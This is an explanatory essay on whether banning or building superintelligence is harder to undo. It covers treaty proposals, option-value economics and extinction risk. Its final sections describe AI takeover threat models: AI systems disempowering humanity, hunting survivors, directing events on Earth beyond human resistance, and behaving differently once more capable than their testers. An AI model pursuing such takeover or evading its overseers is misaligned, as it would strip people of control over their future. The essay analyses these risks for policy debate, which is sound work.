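# Banning or building superintelligence: which choice can be undone?

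## The argument and its terms

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Some prominent AI scientists warn that it could cause human extinction, and some of them want governments to ban it. A ban here means an enforced worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence, however long it is meant to last.

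One argument for banning superintelligence is that governments can lift a ban, whereas superintelligence, once built, might end humanity's ability to choose again. Critics answer that a permanent ban would be just as final, and that bans meant to be temporary can become permanent. Both sides appeal to irreversibility, but they often mean different things by it.

The word "superintelligence" also needs care, because some advocates of a ban include the danger in its definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the treaty itself covers any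 AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The US senator Bernie Sanders, whose proposed legislation Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), spoke of a mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. Anyone who accepts definitions like these has already accepted much of the case against building superintelligence.

The preamble to a public statement of October 2025 describes superintelligence more neutrally, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). Such a system might be obedient, hostile or indifferent. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI at roughly human level across all cognitive domains. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,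 said in September 2026 that the company's Astra model might already qualify as AGI, according to Axios.

### Three premises

Set out in steps, the argument for a ban has three premises:

1. Building superintelligence may close off later choices for good.
2. A ban leaves the choice to build open.
3. Keeping that choice open is worth more than waiting costs.

If all three hold, people today should ban superintelligence for now and leave the decision to successors who will know more.

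Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, states the idea behind the first premise in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He writes that the chance to avoid extinction "will not be offered to us a second time". Scher and colleagues single out superintelligence because humanity would probably survive the other dangers of AI and get another try, even though mass unemployment, engineered pathogens, AI-assisted police states and wars could be unprecedented catastrophes. An AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently would leave nobody able to try again. The first premise contains the word "may", and the argument needs nothing stronger. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence in time, but they base their case for a treaty on a lower figure, the roughly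 10% chance of extinction that many experts give. They argue that no government tolerates such odds in any other field.

The claim that a ban leaves the choice open is about politics and institutions. Repealing a law doesn't require rediscovering anything, but someone must want the repeal, have the authority to enact it and win the vote. A ban that no one ever manages to lift closes off the choice as surely as a physical barrier would.

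Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of waiting under the treaty they propose. The world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would take losses, and some of the monitoring powers could serve authoritarian governments. Anyone who doubts that keeping the choice open is worth these drawbacks can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

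The argument fails in a different way depending on which premise is false. If building superintelligence left every option open, people could stop if it went badly, as with an ordinary experiment, and reversibility would give no special reason to prefer a ban. If bans on technologies never ended, both options would be final, and the question would be which is worse. That question may still have a clear answer, since extinction is worse than stagnation on most views, but the answer would not depend on keeping a choice open.

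The argument also assumes that the ban would work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor reached the frontier. If developers can evade a ban, the least cautious one ends up choosing for everyone. In this comparison, "ban" therefore means one that governments enforce.

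### What "irreversible" means

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" in debates about the environment. Physicists call a process irreversible when it does not run backwards, as milk does not unmix itself from coffee. Doctors use the word for damage that neither the body nor any treatment can repair. Economists use it for a commitment whose costs nobody can recover. For each sense, Manson works out what sort of thing it applies to, and whether it is only a description or also a judgement made by the speaker. The question of judgement matters a good deal here because people rarely call a change irreversible when they are pleased with it. Listeners therefore tend to hear the word as a warning, and they can accept the warning without checking whether the change can be undone.

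In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people go without the oil they would have had during those years. Someone who wants to build superintelligence could correctly say the same of every year under a ban, but since every decision is irreversible in this sense, irreversibility of this kind doesn't distinguish banning superintelligence from building it.

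Sunstein suggests that reversibility is a matter of degree, so the useful question is what it would cost to restore the earlier state, and over what period. People can often return developed land to something like its original condition at considerable expense, but they cannot bring back a species. He also notes that whether an act is reversible depends on how one describes it. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, so the decision to have a highway is reversible, but the decision to use that land for a highway during May is not.

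Adding a threshold to Sunstein's degrees of cost gives a definition of irreversibility. A choice is irreversible if nobody can take the alternative afterward, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost. Applying this definition requires specifying who is choosing, over what period, and how much cost counts as prohibitive. For example, humanity could reverse a ban after eighty years, but nearly everyone alive when it started would have died by then.

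An irreversible loss is one that happens while a choice stands and remains after the choice is reversed. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes such losses as those where nothing can restore the earlier state, or where whatever can be done is not enough. Jones's afternoon and a human life both qualify, as does Sunstein's own trivial example, the loss of a wisdom tooth. Pointing out that a policy involves irreversible losses therefore settles very little until someone says how large they are.

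Sunstein finds two separate ideas behind the concern with irreversibility. The first, from economics, is that keeping a choice open can be worth paying for while important information is missing. Economists call this extra worth option value. The second, from ethics, is that some things, such as a species or a friendship, are unique, and no sum of money can really replace them. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both ideas to medicine and public health. He argues that unique things are not infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against other goods all the time. This caution applies to both sides of the debate over superintelligence, because humanity is irreplaceable and so is each person who might die of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured.

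Sunstein's warning that irreversible effects often lie on all sides of a decision applies here, because delaying a ban may also be hard to undo. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall to about 1/243 of its current level in five years, and inspectors who now need to watch large data centres would have to watch far smaller ones. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years. If he is right, governments that wait to see how things develop may lose the ability to enforce a ban.

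### A valley, a weapon design and a patient

Three simple cases show how irreversible choices and irreversible losses come apart.

A government dams a river and floods a valley. Fifty years later its successor drains the reservoir, and over some decades grass and then trees return. The original choice was reversible at a price, but it caused irreversible losses. The houses are ruined, and if the valley held a plant that grew nowhere else, that plant is extinct. Whether a choice counts as reversible also depends on how much it costs to undo. If removing the dam would bankrupt the country, the choice is irreversible by the definition above, even though removing the dam is physically possible.

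A physicist who publishes a working design for a weapon makes an irreversible choice, even though nobody has yet lost anything. Others may never build the weapon, and any harm depends on what they do next, but the design can't be made secret again. A physicist who keeps it secret today can still publish it tomorrow. The American government faced this problem in 1979, when it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. As Scher and colleagues recount, the government dropped the case as moot because similar information had already come out elsewhere, and an order against one magazine could no longer keep the secret.

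Suppose a hospital postpones a risky operation until surgeons have a safer technique, and a patient dies on the waiting list. The hospital can reverse its policy the next morning, but the policy has already caused an irreversible loss. The case looks worse from the patient's side. Waiting was reversible on every day but the last, but once the patient died, it turned out to have been an irreversible choice all along. Both descriptions are correct, but they differ on whether the hospital or the patient is choosing.

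Supporters of a ban compare building superintelligence to publishing a design, which can't be taken back, and a ban to a hospital postponing treatment, which can still be given later. Opponents reply that some patients may not survive the wait. Critics can also argue that a century-long ban, though it leaves open the option of building superintelligence eventually, rules out building it in time to help people now living. Supporters can likewise describe what building would rule out in narrow terms. For example, any successful attempt would, by definition, end the possibility of a world that has never contained a superintelligence. The comparison is fair only if both sides describe the options at the same level of detail. For a decision about all of humanity, the natural choice is to ask whether later people can still decide.

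### How the proposed bans would end

A "ban" can be repealable or permanent. Later decision-makers can lift a repealable ban, whether or not anybody has written down the conditions for doing so. A permanent ban is never lifted, either by design or because it becomes entrenched in practice. The argument for keeping choices open can support only a repealable ban, so the details of a proposed ban matter.

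The best-known proposal includes conditions for lifting the ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the day Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) covered it. According to the text in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the signatories want a prohibition that governments may not lift until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports the step. Browne signed it, and wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then assemble a coalition for a global prohibition. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that it was a ban or even a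 moratorium in the usual sense, and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definition used here, it is a repealable ban. Governments would have to meet both conditions before lifting it, but meeting them would not oblige governments to lift it. The signatories do not say who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

The more detailed MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration but lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from older arms-control treaties. The rest of the article removes most of the reason to leave, because a state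 that withdrew could still be held to the ban. During the notice period it must hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025). After leaving, it would remain subject to "protective actions", which extend to military strikes on AI hardware.

Article XIV sets out how the parties can end or change the ban together. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, can amend the agreement by consensus and must hold a review conference every three years. Either government could therefore keep the ban in force against the wishes of the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues regard the difficulty of amending the agreement as a strength, because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. They write that the ban should last until AI development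 is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They suggest that evidence of this might include a field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These tests appear in their commentary but not in the articles on revision and duration.

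The draft would keep existing AI chips in use under inspection and let factories go on making them. This engineering decision affects repeal more than the draft's legal clauses do. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chip industry instead, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild it, but judged that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the benefits of current AI. A side effect of keeping the industry is that governments could resume work quickly if they lifted the ban.

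Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a looser version of the conditional ban in *The choice before us*, the last chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Hard global limits would hold AI's general capability to about the human level. If people later decide to go further, with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue, "that option continues to be ours to pursue". Aguirre thus claims that a ban leaves the choice open, but the chapter doesn't describe who would reopen the question or how.

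Miotti calls for an international treaty but offers no terms for ending it. His reason for the treaty, that no technical means of control is in sight, would no longer apply if someone found one. Senator Sanders's bill, announced with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026, combines a pause on advanced AI with a "permanent" ban on superintelligence. Its full text was not yet public when Axios reported on it. In an American statute, "permanent" means only that the law has no expiry date, and any later Congress could repeal the ban.

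A few people do want a permanent ban. One such group is Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience and wants governments to forbid smarter-than-human AI forever. It argues in its proposal that no experiment could ever show that such a system will always stay safe. The group also wants a federal agency to enforce the ban, staffed only by officials who believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible. That requirement would exclude the people who might one day conclude that the ban had served its purpose.

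Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the same demand for similar reasons. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that "a pause is not enough" and compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would have to run forever without a mistake, even as it improved itself and hackers attacked it, which no complex software has ever done. He thinks humanity would give up little under this plan, because narrow systems that cure particular diseases would remain legal.

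This argument differs from the one in three premises. If control is impossible in principle, later generations can learn nothing that would change the verdict, so keeping the choice open has no value for them. The argument therefore depends on the impossibility claim. The weak point of that claim is its standard of proof, because no experiment shows that anything will stay safe forever, and people accept hospitals, dams and governments because the risk is low. Yampolskiy replies that those things fail at a scale humans can recover from, since people have roughly equal power and can restrain one another, whereas a superintelligence would have no equals. His reply justifies demanding a very low risk, but it does not obviously justify demanding zero risk.

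A better case for a ban that is hard to lift does not depend on impossibility. Sunstein observes that people sometimes make sacrifices to get rid of flexibility, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Someone who expects future governments to give in to lobbying or impatience has a reason to make repeal difficult, even while believing that repeal might one day be right. The drawback is that this would also make a justified repeal difficult.

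As of early December 2026, no ban on superintelligence is in force. In June, Miotti counted more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban, while the American government had so far relied on export controls and voluntary reviews of AI models before release. In September, Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that leaders of the top AI companies had suggested they might be open to pausing, but only if everyone stops at the same time, since a company that stops alone loses its place to the others.

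## What it is worth to keep a choice open

The third premise of the argument for a ban is that keeping the choice open is worth more than what is lost by waiting. In the 1970s, economists developed a method for checking such claims about wild land, and they later found that the same mathematics applies to business investment.

### Forests, corn and factories

Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) examines a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. Nobody knew how much the forests would be worth to people in later years. Planners could keep the trees and still cut them down later, but cutting them down could not be undone. Analysts usually ignored this difference, replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average and choosing the option with the larger total. Henry proved that people who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even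 if they are indifferent to risk.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached the same result that year in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They started from a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage treated matters of chance as certain.

Fisher later set out the reasoning in a simple two-period model (Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*). Suppose a planner can develop a piece of land now or wait until next year, when she will know what it is worth both wild and developed. If she waits, she can pick the better use whatever the facts turn out to be. If she commits herself now, she can only pick the use that is better on average. Option value is the difference between the two:

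option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

Here D and W are the future values of the land if developed and if wild, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the facts before choosing can always ignore them and make the choice she would have made without them. Arrow and Fisher called this difference "quasi-option value", because economists already used "option value" for a premium that depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. The shorter name is now the usual one.

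*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value is the value of learning more, on condition that the planner has held off clearing the land. If she has already cleared it, she may still find out next year that a valuable plant grew there, but it will be too late to act on it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a case of this sort, using partly invented figures. In the 1970s, searchers in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and resists several corn viruses. Fisher and Hanemann supposed that a government had to decide whether to develop or preserve the land before anyone knew if the plant would be useful. They put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Development looks far better on average, but there is some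 chance that preservation would turn out better, which gives an option value of $328 million. The government should therefore develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning more would develop for any immediate gain.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the business version. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, building now yields expected sales worth $1,100 for $800, a profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. The firm gives up a year's sales but avoids paying $800 for a factory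 that would be worth $550 if the price fell.

If the factory cost less than $642, though, Pindyck's firm should build at once, because it would lose more in sales by waiting than it would save by avoiding a bad investment. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later developed this approach in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), and Fisher showed that their option value is formally the same as the one from environmental economics.

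### The same sum for superintelligence

The figures in this example are illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones, and these mainly keep the arithmetic simple.

Let V = 100 be the value of a world in which humanity builds superintelligence and it goes well, and let S = 20 be the value of a world that never builds it. A catastrophe is worth 0. Let p = 0.2 be the chance that building now ends in catastrophe. Suppose that waiting would reveal for certain whether building is safe, and that people would then act on the answer.

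| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 | 80 |
| Never build | S | 20 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 | 84 |

Waiting is worth 4 points more than building now, and this difference is the option value. It comes entirely from the one case in five in which building would be catastrophic. In that case, people who wait find this out and settle for 20 points instead of ending up with 0.

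A gain of 4 points is easy to lose. If the delay costs 5% of V, a success is worth 95 instead of 100, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80, the same as building now. More generally, when building now is better than never building, waiting is the better choice as long as the delay costs a smaller share of V than

pS / ((1 − p)V)

With the figures above, this comes to 4/80, or 5%. The most anyone should give up to wait falls to about 2% of V if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and rises to 20% if the chance is 50%.

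The value of S matters just as much, though people debating a ban discuss it less. Someone who thinks a world without superintelligence would be four-fifths as good as one where superintelligence goes well would set S at 80. The gain from waiting would then be 16 points, and a delay could reduce V by up to 20% before building now became the better choice. So two people who agree about the danger can disagree about waiting because one of them values a world without superintelligence much more.

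The example also leaves out the hope, held by supporters of a ban, that people would use the time to reduce the danger and not just learn whether it exists. If researchers made half of the dangerous cases safe, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The gain would be 12 points, three times as large as before, and most of it would come from safety research rather than from keeping a choice open. A ban that also stopped safety research would lose that part.

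### What waiting requires

MichaelA (2023), in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, qualifies the argument that people should hold off on an irreversible action if they can take it later. MichaelA points out that delay helps only if people can expect to make a better-informed decision later. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD likewise treats the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

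The example assumes perfect learning, which is optimistic. If safety tests catch only half of the dangerous designs, waiting is worth 82, and a delay that costs 2.5% of V cancels the gain. If the tests catch every dangerous design but also wrongly reject one safe design in twenty, which people then never build, waiting is worth 80.8 and almost all of the gain is lost. If the tests rejected more than one safe design in sixteen, a rejection would be such weak evidence of danger that people would do better to build anyway, and the option value would be zero.

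Every design, safe or not, would fail the test that Stop AI demands, so we could not use it to tell safe designs from unsafe ones. Anyone who defends a ban as a way of learning needs a test that a safe design could pass.

Learning is also worth most to people who are unsure what to do. With V and S as above, building now and never building are each worth 20 when p is 0.8. Waiting is then worth 36, and the option value peaks at 16. If p is 0.99, the option value falls to less than 1. People who are nearly certain that superintelligence would be fatal, or nearly certain that it would be fine, have little reason to care about keeping the choice open.

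The value of waiting also depends heavily on the chance that later governments could lift the ban. If they found that building was safe but couldn't lift the ban, waiting would yield 20 instead of 100.

The last requirement is that the losses from waiting must be small enough. Ben Bernanke (1980) stated this as a rule for firms in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when putting it off would cost more than the information it expects to gain is worth. For superintelligence, the losses from waiting include the people who would die each year of diseases it might have cured.

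### Would the rule have delayed the industrial revolution?

In February 2024, Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, objected to the option value argument in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a long-running thread on the same forum. He argued that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and all sorts of moral and social changes.

Another user, Emre Kaplan, replied that AI is likely to change the world irreversibly and that people are still learning about it. Kaplan thought a 2 percent better chance of "utopia" over "mediocrity" mattered far more than reaching utopia ten years earlier. Barnett answered that every action is irreversible in a sense, and that large changes are just harder to reverse than small ones. Kaplan's argument would then amount to a general rule of delaying large changes, which Barnett thought would have held up a great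 deal of progress. A third user, Michael_PJ, doubted that people in the eighteenth century could have used any information they gained by delaying industrialisation, but thought delay might have been right if they could have. Michael_PJ's reason was that industrialisation going well doesn't show that caution would have been a mistake at the time.

Barnett is right that someone who delays every large change because it is large will often be wrong, and supporters of a ban need to say more than that superintelligence would be a big and permanent change. But the calculation above does not justify delaying every large change. Suppose someone in 1780 had put the chance that steam engines and cotton mills would end in a catastrophe for all humanity at 1%, which seems high. With the same V and S, a delay would have been worthwhile only if it gave up less than about 0.2% of the benefits. No government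 could have imposed a delay everywhere. Britain also industrialised first, so other countries could watch what happened there before they followed.

A harder version of the objection is that people may estimate p badly. Nobody in 1780 could have calculated the danger of industry, and a frightened observer might have put it at 20%. If the true figure were 5%, that observer would have accepted a delay that lost up to 5% of V, when the right limit was about 1%. Barnett suspects that people usually err by overestimating the danger. In a later post in the thread, Barnett found it hard to name a technology that society clearly regulates too little. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. People who disagree about society's record on regulating technology will start from different estimates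 of p for superintelligence, and the formula can't determine which estimate is right.

In the same units, the extra two percentage points of success in Kaplan's comparison are worth at most 2 points, and a ten-year delay would outweigh them if it reduced V by more than about 2.5%. Ten years is a tiny share of V if V counts everything that might happen over millions of years, but a large share if V counts mainly the people now alive, because many of them would die in that time. Barnett takes the second view in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), basing the case for speed largely on the benefits to billions of people alive today.

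### Learning by building

In their model, Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people learn about the land doesn't depend on developing it, and they call this assumption very important. It is reasonable for wild corn, because botanists can study the plant without developing the land where it grows. It is less obviously reasonable for superintelligence, which nobody has built, and opponents of a ban can object that waiting would teach people very little.

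Two economic models of AI regulation give different answers because they treat learning differently. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back. People learn just by watching time pass. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that there won't be one, whether or not anybody uses the technology.

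Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

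In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, a short delay loses little of their value. In the example, no sector should switch to the slower-growing technology for about the first 18 years, by which time the estimated chance of a disaster has fallen from 20% to about 9%. With the faster-growing technology, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years, but the last ones should wait much longer.

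Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they consider is a temporary ban, which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They prove that some such ban always does better than leaving firms alone. But this result depends on the assumption that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

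Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) changes this assumption. In its model, a regulator decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes the regulator more likely to notice the harm, and without any use the regulator learns nothing. Gans calls this "learning by doing", and calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning".

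Suppose that full adoption brings benefits of 1 in each period, that harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the regulator values the second period at 90% of the first. If there were nothing to learn, adopting AI would make sense only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If the regulator can learn by doing and can withdraw AI once harm appears, adoption makes sense up to a chance of about 39%. Above 25%, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn what to do in the second.

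The result is more mixed when nobody can undo adoption. With the same figures and a 20% chance of harm, a regulator with nothing to learn would adopt AI fully at once, while one who can learn by doing should adopt it at about 69% of full scale and wait for news. At a 26% chance of harm, the regulator with nothing to learn would not adopt AI at all, but the one who can learn should adopt it at about 47%. At 30%, neither should adopt it. In Gans's general findings below, which compare the speed of adoption with and without learning, an optimist is a regulator who would adopt AI without further information, and a pessimist is one who would not.

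| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans thus gives opponents of a ban a respectable argument for building, even when building is irreversible and the builder is somewhat pessimistic. The argument is weak for superintelligence, though, because Gans assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, so a small trial does little harm and the regulator can still respond afterwards. This is plausible for lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are Gans's main concerns. If a single superintelligence could disempower humanity, no trial would be small, and nobody could act on a bad result.

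The objection still weakens the case for waiting. If only building can show whether superintelligence is safe, people learn nothing by waiting and the option value is zero. In the base example, building would then be worth 80 and not building 20, so people should build unless p is above 0.8 or they value the world without superintelligence at much more than 20. Supporters of a ban could still win the argument on those grounds, but they could no longer argue that a ban provides information.

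Their best reply is that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems. The MIRI draft treaty would keep existing AI running under inspection, so researchers could go on testing control methods on it. According to Gans, lab learning works well for drugs and building materials because they behave in use much as they do in tests, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to a product. The worry with superintelligence is that a system may behave differently once it is more capable than its testers. Nobody can rule this out by studying weaker systems, although researchers could check whether methods that work at one level of ability keep working at the next. MIRI's own list of evidence for lifting the ban includes a cautious development project under global monitoring, so even its staff expect to learn some of what they need by building.

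In practice, there may also be options between building superintelligence and not building it. Hanemann noted that some results about option value change when development is a matter of degree. Governments could allow AI up to some level of ability, study it, and then decide about the next level. People would learn by building at each step, provided each step was small enough that people could survive it going wrong.

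### When waiting is irreversible too

In climate policy, unlike in the forest and factory examples, irreversibility is a reason both to act early and to wait. Pindyck (1998) describes both reasons in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and some of the damage they do is permanent, which favors cutting emissions early. But a power company that installs expensive equipment to cut emissions can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small, which favors waiting.

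Charles Kolstad studied the same tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996). People who expect to learn more may want to pollute less today in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less on pollution control in case the money is wasted. In an earlier model that Pindyck summarises, Kolstad found that faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if pollution control involves no unrecoverable costs. If some of the costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty could be a reason to pollute either less or more now.

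The second effect can be large. In Pindyck's simplest model, the harm from pollution rises and falls unpredictably over time, and a government can pay a one-off cost to stop emissions for good. The more unpredictable the harm, the longer the government should wait. For example, if the interest rate is 4% and the harm has no upward or downward trend but typically varies by 20% a year, the government should wait until the harm is twice the level that would justify acting under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

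An opponent of a ban can use this result. A ban also causes losses that nobody can recover, including every year people go without a superintelligence that would have been safe. If the danger is uncertain and people are learning about it, perhaps governments should wait before they ban superintelligence, just as Pindyck's government waits before it cuts emissions.

The reply depends on whether the two kinds of waiting are equally safe. Pindyck's government can still cut emissions in ten years, although there will be more gas in the air. A government that waits ten years to ban superintelligence may find that somebody has already built it. Pindyck notes in an earlier article that a firm has less reason to wait when its opportunity is about to expire, as with a patent that is running out. If Scher and colleagues are right about how fast the computing requirements are falling, the opportunity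 to ban superintelligence is also expiring, while the opportunity to build it will last as long as people keep the knowledge and the factories.

The unrecoverable costs also depend on how governments design the ban. Dismantling the chip industry, which MIRI's draft avoids, would be an expense that nobody gets back if the danger proves small, like the power company's equipment. The climate study *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which modelled uncertainty about the damage from warming, suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A ban that governments could really end could have the same advantage over a permanent one.

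## Whether building superintelligence would close off later choices

The worked example above gave a catastrophe a value of 0 and treated it as final. Premise 1 of the argument for a ban, that building superintelligence may permanently close off later choices, depends on whether treating it as final is fair. Building superintelligence could close off later choices in four ways: people could die out, they could lose control to AI systems, whoever controls the AI could use it to stay in power indefinitely, or the knowledge of how to build superintelligence could spread irreversibly.

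### Extinction

Extinction would permanently take every choice from everyone, including people not yet born. The dispute is about how likely it is. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). That same week Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. TechSpot also quoted him as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone develops AI that outperforms humans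 at every task.

Only the survey asked what would happen if somebody built such a system, which is the question that matters for premise 1. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, whether or not anybody builds superintelligence in that time. Since superintelligence is his main worry, his estimate should be higher for a decade in which somebody does build it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to set these odds. People who quote a chance of "doom" may also mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

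Killing everyone is also much harder than causing a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an extinction scenario has to explain how a harmful process would start, affect the real world, spread, outrun every attempt to stop it and grow into a worldwide catastrophe, and then why survival and recovery would fail. People live far apart and in very different conditions, so a financial collapse or a regional war would fall far short of killing everyone. The paper calls for separate evidence for each step and gives no overall probability.

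The steps are not independent, though. An AI that could defeat every attempt to stop it could probably also hunt down the survivors, so the last steps become likely once the middle ones have happened. If people instead used AI to engineer a pandemic, nothing would pursue the survivors, and scattered groups would have a better chance.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill judges it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those figures, human extinction would leave it empty no more than about one time in four. If AI killed humanity, the AI would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Someone might still be making choices, but it would not be people.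 Calling that a loss depends on believing, as most people do, that human choices would be better.

### Loss of control

Humans could survive the building of superintelligence and still lose control of their future. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in Toronto in which Paul Christiano defined an AI takeover. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September. In a takeover as he defined it, AI systems pursue goals and direct what happens on Earth, much as humans do now, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did.

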